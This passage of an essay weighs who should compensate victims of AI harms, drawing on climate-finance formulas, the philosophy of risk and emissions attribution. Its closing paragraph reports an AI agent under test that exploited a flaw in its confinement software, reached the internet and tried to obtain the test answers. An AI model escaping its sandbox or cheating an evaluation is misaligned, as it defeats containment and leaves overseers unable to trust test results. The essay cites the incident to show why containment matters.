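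One reply is that a payment based on ability to pay can still be compulsory. Income tax rises with income, but people have to pay it, and few people think a state pension is charity. The climate fund is mostly aid because states never agreed on a binding rule for contributions. Vulnerable countries would probably have received far more from a binding charge on national income than from voluntary pledges, even if the pledges had come with an admission of responsibility. But the charge would not have established that anyone had wronged them.

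The political theorist Alex McLaughlin argues in a thesis on climate costs that ability to pay can be defended on its own merits and can also stand in for historical responsibility. Most rich countries burned a lot of coal and oil, so charging the rich is a rough way of charging past emitters. Wealth is a much weaker proxy for responsibility for AI, because countries such as Austria became rich without building frontier models. Victims of AI who accepted money on the basis of ability to pay would therefore give up more than climate victims do, unless the payment left them free to sue the developer.

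### How rich is an AI developer?

Caney holds that the duty to pay falls on anything that can possess wealth, including corporations. Persson and Hedlund found that ability could not be dismissed as a ground for responsibility over AI, though by ability they meant knowledge and power as well as money. For compensation, money is the ability that matters, and there are several ways to measure how much a company has.

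Market value is the total value of a company's shares. Revenue is what its customers pay it. Free cash flow is the cash left after it has paid for its running costs and investments. These two companies are invented, and the figures are in billions of dollars.

| | AI developer | Supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | 800 | 60 |
| Yearly revenue | 50 | 150 |
| Running costs | 35 | 143 |
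| Investment | 40 | 4 |
| Free cash flow | −25 | 3 |

If the developer and the supermarket split a $1 billion bill in proportion to market value, the developer would pay about $930 million. It would pay $250 million if they split the bill by revenue, and nothing if they split it by free cash flow.

Free cash flow is the least convincing of these measures. The developer is short of cash because it chose to spend $40 billion on data centres, which it expects will make it even richer. Few creditors would accept that a family couldn't pay its debts because it had just bought a second house. If the bill depended on free cash flow, a developer could also reduce it by expanding faster.

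Market value gives a better idea of how much the developer could raise. The developer could cover its $930 million by selling new shares worth just over 0.1 per cent of the company. But this works only while investors remain confident, and a serious accident could destroy their confidence just when victims needed the money. Revenue is steadier, but it makes the supermarket look three times as able to pay as the developer, even though the supermarket spends nearly all of its revenue on groceries and wages. An average of market value over several years seems reasonable for payments collected in good times. After an accident, the company's ability to pay depends on how much cash it can still raise.

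Ability to pay gives no reason to charge rich AI developers but not rich supermarkets. Anyone who wants to charge only the developers is using cause or benefit to decide who pays, and ability to pay only to divide the cost among them.

### How rich is a country?

Moellendorf (2020), in *Responsibility for Increasing Mitigation Ambition*, proposes measuring a state's ability by its level of human development, which a UN index scores by combining income, health and education. He bases this on the climate convention's right to promote sustainable development, which he interprets as protecting each state's freedom to lift its people out of poverty. Doing so has taken a lot of energy. As China's score on the index rose from 0.499 to 0.738 between 1990 and 2015, its electricity use per person rose eightfold. On this view, the most developed states should therefore do most of the work of cutting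 emissions. A large bill for damages could also slow a poor country's development, though Moellendorf isn't writing about compensation.

Moellendorf rejects historical responsibility partly because of who would pay. If states paid only for emissions since 1990, much of the cost would fall on newly industrialising countries in Asia, especially China. Charging for much older emissions would be unfair because the emitters had no warning. Moellendorf thinks it can be fair to make people pay for harm they took care to avoid, but only if they know the rule before they act, and people emitting in 1900 could not have known it.

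Governments can still warn AI developers by announcing the rule before the next model is trained or released. The concern about development partly applies to AI, since China is one of the two main host countries and is less developed than countries such as Denmark. But paying for accidents with frontier models is less likely to keep Chinese households poor than paying for climate damage from the power stations that supply their electricity.

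A development index describes how well people live on average, not how large a country's economy is, so it can't produce a bill by itself. The UN has a method that does. Every three years, the General Assembly adopts a scale of assessments, which sets the percentage of the UN's regular budget that each member must pay. The calculation has four main steps:

1. The UN takes each country's gross national income, averaged over periods of three and six years, as United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* explains.
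2. For countries below an income threshold, it subtracts 12.5 per cent of their debt, according to Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Must Increase Diplomatic Pressure*.
3. If a country's income per person is below the world average, the UN reduces its counted income by 80 per cent of the gap. A country at half the average gets a reduction of 40 per cent.
4. It converts the results into shares and applies the limits set by the UN General Assembly. Nobody pays less than 0.001 per cent or more than 22 per cent, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 per cent.

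The discount in step 3 shrinks gradually as a country gets richer, which largely avoids the sudden jump that Knight criticises. The 22 per cent ceiling is harder to reconcile with ability to pay. Only the United States reaches it, and the Better World Campaign (2025) notes that no other developed country has such a cap.

The United States pays 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget for 2025 to 2027, China 20.004 per cent and Japan 6.930 per cent (The Japan Times, 2024). The UN General Assembly set Germany's share at 5.692 per cent. If states used this scale to raise $1 billion for victims of AI, the United States would owe $220 million and China $200 million. Japan and Germany, which have no frontier developer, would owe about $126 million between them. Countries other than the United States and China, the two main hosts of frontier developers, would pay 58 per cent. Even the poorest would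 owe at least $10,000, although some of them might be among the victims.

A binding scale doesn't guarantee payment either. The United States is the largest contributor to the UN budget and also the largest defaulter, according to Global Issues' *The Biggest Single Contributor to the UN Budget* (2025). The article also quotes a proposal to replace the formula with a small percentage of each country's national income. This flat rate would be easier to understand, but it would have the drawback that Shue's example illustrates.

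### Combining the principles

Shue argues that negotiators may not need to choose one principle, because three reasons all support having rich industrialised states bear the initial costs of dealing with global environmental problems. These states caused most of the damage to the atmosphere, they have the most resources, and it would be unfair to ask people without enough to live on to pay. With AI, the reasons point less consistently to the same countries. The United States and China rank highest on both cause and ability to pay, but Japan and Germany would owe very little if payments were based on cause.

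Caney's proposal combines two principles: polluters who can afford it first pay for the harm they caused, and the wealthy then pay for the rest.

States already pay for UN peacekeeping through another mixed formula. According to UN rates for 2025, the five permanent members of the Security Council each pay about 19 per cent more than their regular share. China's rate rises from 20.004 to 23.785 per cent. The surcharge reflects their special role in peace and security rather than their wealth. States could add a similar surcharge for countries that host frontier AI developers.

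#### A formula for the climate fund

Aggarwal and Manimaran of CEEW published a formula for sharing contributions to the climate fund. They scored 150 countries on eleven indicators of responsibility, capability and vulnerability, weighting the three equally. The indicators include cumulative emissions, income per person and the share of the population affected by disasters. They divided the countries into five groups and asked only the 25 "Most Responsible" to meet a minimum contribution. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates are in that group, but China is not.

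To set the minimum, they started from $290 billion, the low end of an estimate of developing countries' losses in 2030, and calculated shares of it from GDP, cumulative emissions and population. They arrived at 0.08 per cent of GDP, which was the American figure, and applied it to the whole group. This would raise almost $60 billion a year, including:

| Contributor | Minimum per year, billions of dollars |
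|---|---|
| United States | 22.02 |
| Germany | 3.52 |
| Japan | 3.04 |
| United Kingdom | 2.75 |
| France | 2.39 |

Germany would owe about 35 times as much every year as it pledged at COP28.

A country's emissions affect whether it pays but not what share of its GDP it pays, because the rate is the same for every country in the group. The United Arab Emirates emits 25.5 tonnes of greenhouse gas per person and the United States 17.7 tonnes, yet both would pay 0.08 per cent of GDP. Within the group, contributions are therefore based on ability to pay, at a flat rate. A flat rate is less troubling among rich countries than in Shue's example, because paying it would not cause hunger in any of them.

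Moellendorf criticises formulas that combine several principles by giving each a weight. He doubts that anyone can choose the weights without being arbitrary, and expects diplomats to argue about them endlessly. Giving weight to principles other than ability to pay can also make a less developed state pay more than a richer one. Aggarwal and Manimaran's equal weights are simple, but would be hard to prove correct to a government that lost money because of them.

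#### Dividing a bill of 1,000

In this invented example, an AI accident leaves a bill of 1,000. Country X hosts the developers that did most to cause the accident. Y is a rich country with no frontier developer, but its businesses use AI and its pension funds own shares in X's developers. Z is a middle-income country with a small AI industry.

| Rule | Shares of X, Y and Z | X pays | Y pays | Z pays |
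|---|---|---|---|---|
| By cause | 80%, 5%, 15% | 800 | 50 | 150 |
| By benefit | 50%, 35%, 15% | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| By ability | 40%, 45%, 15% | 400 | 450 | 150 |
| 60% by cause, 40% by ability | 64%, 21%, 15% | 640 | 210 | 150 |

Under the hybrid in the last row, Y pays 60 per cent of 50 and 40 per cent of 450, which comes to 210.

X and Y together pay 850 under every rule, as Shue would expect, so Z has no financial reason to prefer one rule over another. But charging by ability to pay instead of by cause makes Y's bill nine times as large and halves X's. Y would therefore prefer to charge by cause and X by ability, and each could describe its preference as a matter of justice.

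The 60/40 split could be a political compromise, in which case Moellendorf's objection applies. X could demand 40/60 instead, which would cut its bill to 560 and raise Y's to 290, and nobody could show that X was wrong. On Caney's approach, the split would depend on evidence. The 600 would be the harm that investigators had traced to parties able to pay for it, and the other 400 would be the remainder. If they later traced another 100, divided among the three countries in the same proportions, X would owe 680 and Y 170. The countries would still argue about how much harm could be traced to whom, but an investigation might settle that.

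The choice also affects how much X gains from making its developers more careful. Suppose better safeguards would have prevented 200 of the harm, all of it caused by X. X would have saved the full 200 if countries were charged by cause, but only 80 if they were charged by ability to pay. In the second case, Y would have saved 90 without doing anything.

It also affects what the payments mean. Y pays 210 under the hybrid, and it could pay 180 of that without admitting any fault, because that part is based on its ability to pay. The same is true of only 160 of X's 640.

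## Can compensation be owed for a risk before anyone is harmed?

The climate fund responds to harm that is already occurring. Nepal could ask for money after its flood, but no country can claim for a flood that might happen in 2040. The largest AI risks have not caused harm yet and may never do so. If compensation is owed only after a catastrophe, the people at risk have no claim today, and the developer may be bankrupt by the time they have one.

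The argument for AI compensation would therefore be much stronger if exposing others to a chance of harm created a debt even if no harm followed. Persson and Hedlund held that creating a risk can bring a special duty, but they meant a duty to guide AI, not to compensate the people put at risk.

### Is exposure to risk already a loss?

*'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen, 2022) describes a woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate. She pulls the trigger once, the gun doesn't fire, and she never does it again. If the housemate finds out, she may suffer ordinary harms such as fear, the cost of a lock or having to move out. If she never finds out, it is much less clear that she has lost anything, although the act was plainly wrong.

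Courts and scholars often treat harm as a general requirement for compensation, as Adar and Perry document in *Negligence Without Harm* (2023). They want to drop that requirement for negligence. If the law aims to prevent unacceptable risks, they argue, it doesn't have to wait for an injury and then use one person's damages to deter everyone else. American courts are divided over claims by people who sue because a product might injure them later. Scheuerman argues in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure* (2024) that such claims should fail because a risk alone does not set back anyone's interests.

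The legal scholar Claire Finkelstein defends the opposite view in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003). As Bowen presents her argument, people want not to be at risk, and it is bad for them when others frustrate that desire. Bowen replies that people usually want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid harm. Someone who hopes for snow so that he can go skiing gains nothing from the snow if he stays at home. Likewise, the housemate's wish to be safe from risk matters only because of the wish not to be shot, and the housemate was not shot.

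Bowen also objects to the arithmetic of counting risk as a harm. Suppose Ann has a 50 per cent chance of an electric shock and Ben a 25 per cent chance. Both then receive the same shock, which does 100 units of harm. If a risk is a harm in proportion to its probability, Ann has suffered 150 units and Ben 125, which seems wrong, because the same thing happened to both. Finkelstein answers that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so both end up with 100. But then the shock itself makes Ann only 50 units worse off and Ben 75, and it is hard to see why the same shock should do less damage to the person who was more likely to get it.

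Absorption would also make a compensation fund overpay, because the fund would pay the full price of the risk in advance and then top up the victims afterwards. Ann would receive 50 for the risk and another 50 if the shock came, which averages 75 for a risk worth 50.

#### Perry on probability

Stephen Perry, a legal philosopher, denies that risk is a harm. Handfield and Pisciotta explain in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* that his argument depends on two meanings of probability. Epistemic probability is how likely a reasonable person should think something is, given the evidence. Objective probability, as Perry interprets it, is how often harm actually follows from acts of a certain kind.

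Perry thinks only objective probability could amount to a harm. If we had good reason to fear a 25 per cent chance of injury but the true chance was zero, nobody lost anything. But an objective probability depends on which acts we group together. If a revolver has one bullet in six chambers and the cylinder is spun before each pull of the trigger, about one pull in six fires the bullet. If we count only pulls with the cylinder in exactly the position it was in on an occasion when the gun didn't fire, none does. If physical laws fix every outcome, then describing the acts in enough detail makes every probability either one or zero. Whether someone has been harmed shouldn't depend on how narrowly we group the acts.

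Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, similarly opposes liability for risk measured by frequency, at least if liability requires harm. The problem is worse for an AI catastrophe, because there are no past ones to count, so a figure such as 1 in 1,000 can only be a judgment based on the evidence.

According to the student law journal *LEX LOCI 2013* (2013), Finkelstein answers that Perry's argument works only if final injuries are the only losses that deserve compensation. Handfield and Pisciotta give a better reply by dropping the claim that risk is a harm. Exposing someone to danger can wrong her without harming her, and we judge wrongdoing by what a person could reasonably have known. The woman with the gun acted wrongly even if a physicist later proves that it could not have fired. Perry himself does not conclude that the law may compensate only harm.

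#### Lost options and fear

John Oberdiek argues that people exposed to a risk lose some of their freedom to plan their lives. Someone who lays a trap in a field takes away the option of walking there safely, even from people who never go near it. Bowen objects that the sleeping housemate had no choice to lose at the time. Babies can't yet make autonomous choices at all, but playing Russian roulette with a baby is surely no better than playing it with an adult.

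Oberdiek's idea fits some AI risks well. A patient who no longer dares to let her clinic store her records online has lost an option. But a farmer who faces a tiny chance that military AI will start a war can't do anything to avoid that risk, so it is hard to say which option he has lost. The theory seems least suited to the most general risks, which are also the ones that worry people most.

In the chapter on prohibition, compensation and risk in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asks why we don't let people break each other's arms as long as they pay for it. His answer is that many people who were never injured would still live in fear, and payments to the injured would not compensate them for that fear. He saw this as a reason to prohibit some acts instead of charging for them. He also thought that people who are barred from a normal activity because it might be dangerous,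 such as epileptics who may not drive, deserve compensation for the disadvantage. A developer barred from training a frontier model would have difficulty making the same claim, because training one is hardly a normal part of life.

However, fear is a poor measure of what a developer owes, because it depends more on publicity than on danger. If compensation were based on fear, a developer could owe money to millions of people frightened by a false rumour about a harmless model, while a secretive company with a dangerous model would owe nothing to people who had never heard of it.

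### A right not to be put at risk

Like Handfield and Pisciotta, David McCarthy makes the risk people impose central to their liability. He argues for this in *Liability and risk* (1996), where he criticises the standard view that people are liable only for harm they have caused. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), he bases his view on a right that others not impose risks of harm on us.

The right not to be put at risk isn't absolute. If it were, nobody would be allowed to drive to work. The benefits of an activity can justify a small risk, but a larger risk needs a larger benefit. Someone who infringes the right with good reason can still owe compensation. If you are away on holiday and I take some of your medicine to save my life, I have done nothing wrong, but I still have to pay you for it.

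A developer might reply that its models add too little to any one person's danger for a right to be at stake. McCarthy imagines a man who wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical cheaply. Dumping it in a pond gives one neighbour a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, while pouring it into a river gives a million people a 1-in-1,000,000 chance each. If only high individual risks counted, the pond might be forbidden and the river allowed, though pouring it into the river would kill one person on average. AI is more like the river, since its worst risks are small for each person but reach billions of people.

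McCarthy describes two ways to compensate someone for a risk. If I expose you to a 1-in-10 chance of losing $100, I can pay you $10 now, or I can guarantee to pay you $100 if the loss occurs. With a reliable guarantee, you end up no worse off whatever happens, so you have been compensated even if you never receive any money.

He prefers the guarantee in most cases. It requires far fewer payments, and the people who were hurt are easier to find than everyone who might have been. It also doesn't require knowing the probability of harm, which experts dispute for AI.

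This approach differs from ordinary liability when the person who imposes the risk can't keep the promise to pay. Otherwise, one could object that the two are the same, since people pay when they hurt someone and pay nothing for near misses. McCarthy acknowledges that nothing guarantees people will comply. If McCarthy is right, a developer that could never pay for a catastrophe is leaving people uncompensated today, whereas under ordinary liability it owes nothing until the catastrophe happens.

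### Ten cents now or a hundred dollars later

Suppose AI carries a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that costs $500 billion, shared equally by 5 billion people. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the cost:

1/1,000 × $500 billion = $500 million a year

| | Payment in advance | Payment after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $500 million every year | $500 billion, once |
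| Per person | 10 cents a year | $100 |
| What the payer must know | The probability and the likely cost | Who caused the accident and what it cost |
| What can go wrong | People have spent the money when the accident comes | The payer can't pay |

Ten cents a year is fair only to someone who is indifferent to risk. Most people would want more, because they would rather avoid a large loss than receive its average value. Delivering each payment to 5 billion people would probably also cost more than the 10 cents each person receives. Over eighty years a person would collect $8, and would then have to bear a $100 loss without further compensation.

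In practice the loss would not fall equally either. If the same $500 billion fell on 5 million people, each would lose $100,000. Everyone would have received 10 cents a year, which would not help someone who had lost a house. So a payment in advance can be fair when it is made and still leave the victims destitute.

A promise to pay afterwards avoids this, but only if the money exists. If the developer responsible could raise at most $50 billion, each victim would get $10 instead of $100, and the promise would be worth 1 cent a year to each person instead of 10. The other 9 cents, or $450 million a year across all 5 billion people, would be uncompensated risk.

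That shortfall is the most convincing reason to think a developer owes something before any harm occurs. The developer need not pay every household in advance, but it has to make its promise to compensate victims believable by buying insurance, setting money aside or paying into a fund that could cover them. A separate worry is whether such payments would amount to a licence to create the risk.

### Pooling and borrowing

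Handfield and Pisciotta suggest a rule that combines the two kinds of payment. Everyone who imposes a risk is liable for its expected cost, but the money goes only to people who are hurt. In their example, ten drivers each impose a 5 per cent risk of a $200 injury on each of the other nine. Each driver is liable for $10 per person put at risk, or $90, so the pool totals $900. That covers 4.5 injuries, the average number. Six injuries would cost $1,200, leaving the pool $300 short.

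Larger pools are more reliable when accidents are independent. If 10,000 clinics each had a 1-in-1,000 chance every year that their AI would cause a $1 million accident, they should expect about ten accidents a year. If every clinic paid in $2,000 each year, twice its expected loss, the pool would run short in about one year in 600.

The $500 billion accident is different because there is only one such risk. A fund that collected only the expected loss each year would take 1,000 years to cover one accident without interest, and there is a 63 per cent chance that the accident would happen at least once in that time. With interest at 2 per cent above inflation, it would still take about 154 years. Adding other AI catastrophes to the pool would help less than adding more clinics, because developers use similar methods and thousands of companies may rely on the same model, so one flaw could cause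 many accidents at once.

If the accident happened after ten years, the fund would hold $5 billion, or $1 for each person. It could borrow the other $495 billion. At 3 per cent, the interest alone would be almost $15 billion a year, about thirty times what the fund collects. Repaying the debt over thirty years would take about $25 billion a year, or fifty times the original annual contributions. The developers might be bankrupt by then, so sensible lenders would want a promise from governments that can raise taxes. Much of the cost would then fall on people who had no part in creating the risk.

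The fund could instead arrange the money beforehand, as Jamaica did with its catastrophe bond. Investors would deposit $500 billion and lose it if the accident happened. If they wanted an extra 3 per cent a year for taking that risk, the cover would cost $15 billion a year, again thirty times the expected loss. A credible guarantee against a rare and enormous accident would therefore cost far more than the expected loss. Developers would have to pay that higher price or accept that governments were backing them for free.

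### The cost of taking precautions

Some risks cost money before anything goes wrong, because people pay to protect themselves. A housemate who buys a lock, for example, has already lost the price of the lock. Claiming compensation for these costs avoids much of the argument about whether risk is itself a harm. Some American courts have made companies that exposed people to toxic chemicals pay for medical check-ups before anyone fell ill.

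A recent example comes from cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank logins and private messages. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both companies are moving their own systems to newer "post-quantum" standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. These standards are designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

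The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. Three American agencies had already said on 2 December that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On the same day one of them, the National Security Agency, told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the agency also called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice. The experts Geller (2026) interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly.

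The Bank of England told lenders to switch to post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible (PYMNTS, *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast*, 2026). Switching quickly is expensive. *Banks Face Multibillion-Dollar Cyber Overhaul* (Quinn, 2026) reports that banks face a bill in the billions, and IBM's chief executive expects the work to take about 2 per cent of companies' technology spending over the next two years (EconoTimes, *IBM CEO Predicts Quantum-Safe Upgrades Could Take 2% of Enterprise Tech Spending*, 2026). IBM helps customers with these upgrades, so it has an interest in the forecast.

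Most of that bill would have had to be paid anyway. An American executive order in June had already set deadlines between 2030 and 2035 for government systems. In September, Meghji (2026) pointed out in *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?* that banks faced deadlines from foreign supervisors and from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. The discoveries may have added the extra cost of doing the work in a hurry.

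Suppose a bank planned to spend $100 million on the switch in 2033 and now has to do it in 2027. At 4 per cent interest, $79 million set aside in 2027 would have grown to cover the 2033 bill, so paying early costs the bank $21 million. If rushed work adds another $15 million, the extra cost is $36 million, not the full price of the switch. Some of that may be due to progress in quantum computing rather than AI.

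#### Would anyone owe the bank that money?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI presented its findings as a matter of compensation, and the case only illustrates how such a claim might work. A claim against the companies looks weak because they didn't create the flaws, which have always existed in the mathematics. A surveyor who finds a crack in a house doesn't owe the owner a repair. The companies argue that finding flaws early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. Charging them for the upgrade would give the next company a reason not to look for flaws, or not to disclose them.

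The claim is stronger against a developer that sells a model able to find such flaws and does little to stop attackers from using it. That developer would add to the danger, whereas the surveyor only reports it. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards on their models for this reason. Still, a bank would have to show that it hurried because of that developer's model and not because of quantum computers, a foreign government or somebody else's AI.

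Upgrading encryption is like building a seawall, which climate finance treats as adaptation. The comparison suggests that AI compensation may need separate money for precautions, since a fund limited to harm would pay a hospital after attackers stole its records but wouldn't help it keep them out. A large bank can pay for its own upgrade, but a hospital in a poor country may have to choose between new encryption and new beds, and it would remain exposed to attack if it chose the beds.

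The comparison also holds for harm that can no longer be prevented. The National Security Agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can. New encryption won't protect messages that a spy copied last year, just as a new seawall won't help a village that has already flooded. But emitters helped raise the sea, whereas AI companies didn't weaken the old encryption, so an islander has a stronger claim to the cost of a seawall than the bank has to the cost of its upgrade.

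### When there is nobody left to pay

All these arrangements assume that someone who can pay and someone who can be paid will both survive. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* argues that accident law is incomplete because it works by repairing losses, and nobody can repair a death. Deadly risks therefore also have to be regulated directly.

Payment in advance seems to offer a way to compensate people for a risk of death. Handfield and Pisciotta discuss a hospital visitor whom scientists accidentally expose to radiation, which slightly raises her chance of a fatal cancer. Money would mean little to her once she was dying, but she might have accepted a reasonable sum beforehand for so small a risk. Workers in dangerous jobs similarly accept higher wages in return for the risks they take.

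That works for one visitor because her family, her hospital and the courts would outlast her, but it doesn't work for an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity. No developer could get everyone's agreement, and nobody can accept money on behalf of people who would lose the chance to be born. McCarthy himself thinks some risks are so great that, in normal circumstances, no benefit could justify imposing them. A fund could still spend money on making such a catastrophe less likely, but it couldn't compensate people afterwards, because both they and the bank holding the money would be gone.

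## Can AI harm be traced to its source as climate damage can?

A promise to compensate the victims of an AI accident is worth little if nobody can tell whose system caused it. People who want to sue over climate damage have faced a similar difficulty for two decades, because every emitter can blame the others. Researchers have partly overcome it through attribution, which means estimating how much of a harm is due to a given cause or actor. They can now estimate the damage from one oil company's emissions, though with a wide margin of error. AI has no equivalent method, but some AI harms don't need one, because a developer's own records show what its system did.

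### From an oil company to a lost income

Nobody can follow carbon dioxide from one refinery to a heatwave in India. Researchers instead compare the world as it was with a simulated world in which one emitter released nothing. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, did this for 111 fossil-fuel companies in three steps:

1. From emitter to warming. They took each company's emissions from a public database, including the gas released when customers burn its fuel. A simplified climate model then calculated the world's temperature with and without those emissions. Chevron accounted for about 0.025°C of the warming in 2020, out of a little over 1°C.
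2. From warming to local heat. Eighty simulations with larger climate models show how much hotter each region's five hottest days of the year become as the world warms. ExxonMobil's emissions made those days 0.036°C hotter on average between 1991 and 2020.
3. From local heat to lost income. Economic records show how growth responds to extreme heat. Tropical regions lose more than one percentage point of growth for each extra degree on their five hottest days, while temperate regions lose much less. Economies recover after two or three years, and the calculation allows for this.

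By this method, heat caused by Chevron's emissions cost the world $1.98 trillion between 1991 and 2020, and heat caused by the emissions of all 111 companies cost $28 trillion. Callahan and Mankin repeated the calculation 10,000 times with different assumptions. For Chevron, 90 per cent of the results fell between $0.79 trillion and $3.57 trillion. That range is wide, but even the 99 per cent range is entirely above zero.

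The middle step can also deal with a single event instead of a thirty-year trend. One common method compares how likely the event is with and without warming. If warming raises the yearly chance of a flood from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, it is responsible for two-thirds of the risk:

share due to warming = 1 − (1% ÷ 3%) = 2/3

Nobody produced such a figure for Nepal's rockfall. Callahan and Mankin think this measure often suits human losses poorly, because the damage may depend on an event's severity rather than its likelihood. They instead estimated how much hotter each company had made four famous heatwaves. They put Chevron's share of France's 2003 losses at $3 billion, with a range of $50 million to $7 billion. For Russia in 2010, the range ran from a $7.7 billion loss to a $1 billion gain, so a Russian claimant could not be sure that Chevron had cost the country anything.

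The two researchers had published a similar calculation for countries in 2022, using average temperatures. They found that emissions from the United States, China, Russia, Brazil and India had caused $6 trillion in lost income between 1990 and 2014. The United States was responsible for 16.5 per cent of all the losses they counted and China for 15.8 per cent. Cold countries such as Canada gained from warming, but the researchers did not subtract those gains from losses in the tropics.

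The calculation included only damage that stood out clearly from the uncertainty. Pakistan emitted an average of 35 million tonnes of carbon a year and Bolivia 32 million, yet $130 billion of losses were attributed to Pakistan and none to Bolivia. Bolivia's emissions presumably did almost as much harm as Pakistan's, so the cut-off would be a poor way to divide a bill, though scientists have good reason to use it.

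### What the estimates leave open

Callahan and Mankin go too far in declaring the scientific case for climate liability "closed", because their figures cover only heat. *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors*, an article from the researchers' own university, Dartmouth, notes that people in North Carolina could not readily use the method for the flood and wind damage from Hurricane Helene, which exceeded $50 billion. The link between heat and income is also an average over many places and years, so it may not hold for a particular region.

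The simulation removes Chevron but leaves the rest of the oil trade unchanged, although without Chevron, other companies would surely have sold some of that oil. The $1.98 trillion therefore measures the harm from emissions linked to Chevron, not how much richer the world would be if the company had never been founded. This is the right figure for anyone who rejects the excuse that a rival would have done the same.

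The result also depends on who counts as the emitter. Chevron's total and Germany's total both include the exhaust of a driver burning Chevron fuel in Germany, so a court that charged both in full would collect twice for the same emissions. Attributing emissions to the countries that consume the goods, instead of those that burn the fuel, lowers the damage linked to China by 9 per cent and raises it by 10 to 20 per cent for some European countries.

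The damage attributed to an emitter also depends on the starting date. An emitter responsible for 5 per cent of the world's emissions caused $4.2 trillion in heat losses if the count starts in 1850. That falls to $3.3 trillion from 1977, when ExxonMobil made its first known accurate forecast of warming, and to $2.5 trillion from 1990. Scientific evidence can't determine which date to use, because the choice depends on whether ignorance excuses earlier emissions.

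Newer work extends attribution to other emitters and other kinds of harm. *Even Small Companies Can Save Lives by Reducing Emissions* (2025) covers smaller firms and measures harm in deaths from heat and cold instead of dollars, though it leaves out storms and indirect effects such as conflict. The same flood does more dollar damage in a rich town than in a poor one, and counting deaths avoids this problem. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (2026) concludes that rich countries should receive compensation, partly because damage there counts for so much in dollars and partly because its main analysis charges for current emissions but not historical ones. A poor country using attribution in a claim would have to defend both its starting date for counting emissions and its way of valuing losses.

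### Two ways to divide the damage

Even if everyone agreed on the total damage, they could divide it among emitters in different ways. One rule charges by share:

payment = total damage × (actor's emissions ÷ all emissions)

Another charges by removal, as Callahan and Mankin do:

payment = total damage − damage that would have occurred without the actor

The removal rule resembles the common legal question of whether the loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. If damage rises in proportion to emissions, both rules give the same answer. But damage often rises faster, because a second degree of warming does more harm than the first.

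Suppose damage equals the square of warming, and two emitters each add one unit of warming. Total warming is then 2 and damage is 4. If each emitter owes a share of the damage proportional to the warming it added, each owes 2. If each owes the damage that would not have happened without it, each owes 3, because the other emitter alone would have caused damage of 1. Under this second rule, the two would together pay 6 for damage of 4.

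The removal rule charges too much here because it bills both emitters for the same damage. Each would have caused damage of 1 alone, and the remaining 2 arises only when both emit, so removing either one eliminates it. A common remedy, the Shapley value, averages what each emitter adds over every possible order of arrival. Whoever comes first adds 1 and whoever comes second adds 3, so each owes 2, and the bills add up to the total damage of 4.

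For heat losses, the choice of rule matters little. Callahan and Mankin found that each extra percentage point of global emissions adds about $834 billion in losses, almost regardless of how much others emit. Calculated separately, the losses attributed to the five largest companies add up to $9.4 trillion, while removing all five companies' emissions at once reduces losses by about $9 trillion.

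The choice matters a great deal when harm is all or nothing. If a seawall can hold back a rise of 50 centimetres and two emitters each raise the sea by 30, the town floods. It would have stayed dry if either one had not emitted, so measured by removal, each owes for the whole town. Many AI harms are also all or nothing. For example, an attacker either gets into a network or doesn't.

### What could replace the tonne?

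Climate researchers can divide the damage at all because they have a good unit:

- A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever anyone emits it, since the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere.
- People can count it. Companies report how much oil, gas and coal they produce, and chemists know how much carbon dioxide each fuel gives off.
- The physics that connects the gas to warming is well understood.

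A tonne of a given greenhouse gas warms the planet by the same amount whether a careful or a reckless company emitted it, but an AI developer's care may determine whether there is any harm at all.

Training compute, the calculation used to build a model, comes closest to the tonne of carbon dioxide as a measure because chips and electricity leave records. But compute used to predict protein shapes is less dangerous than compute used to teach a model to attack networks. If payments were based on compute, two companies that trained identical models would owe the same amount even if only one released its model with safeguards. As training methods improved, a newcomer could also build an equally dangerous model with less compute and owe less.

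Usage, such as the number of tasks a company's models perform, is more closely related to harm, because a model can only do harm when someone runs it. However, nearly all tasks are harmless, and one in a billion may do all the damage. If charges were based on the average harm per task, a company whose models translate recipes would pay the same rate as one whose models carry out cyberattacks. Nobody can count the tasks that people run on downloaded models, either.

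Revenue is easy to audit, but it has little to do with how much harm a developer causes. If payments were based on revenue, a company that gave away a dangerous model would owe nothing for it. Revenue fits the beneficiary-pays and ability-to-pay principles better than polluter pays, because it measures how much a developer gains or can afford.

Tests of dangerous capability, such as how often a model breaks into a test network, come closest to measuring what people fear. But tests for different dangers have no common scale, so nobody knows how many points for breaking into networks equal one point for helping to design a pathogen. The scores also measure only what a model could do, while actual harm depends on who can use it and how well the developer contains it.

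In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an agent could find known software flaws. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the agent found a bug in the software meant to confine it, got onto the internet and tried to get the test answers from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Better containment would have prevented the harm, even with an equally capable agent.

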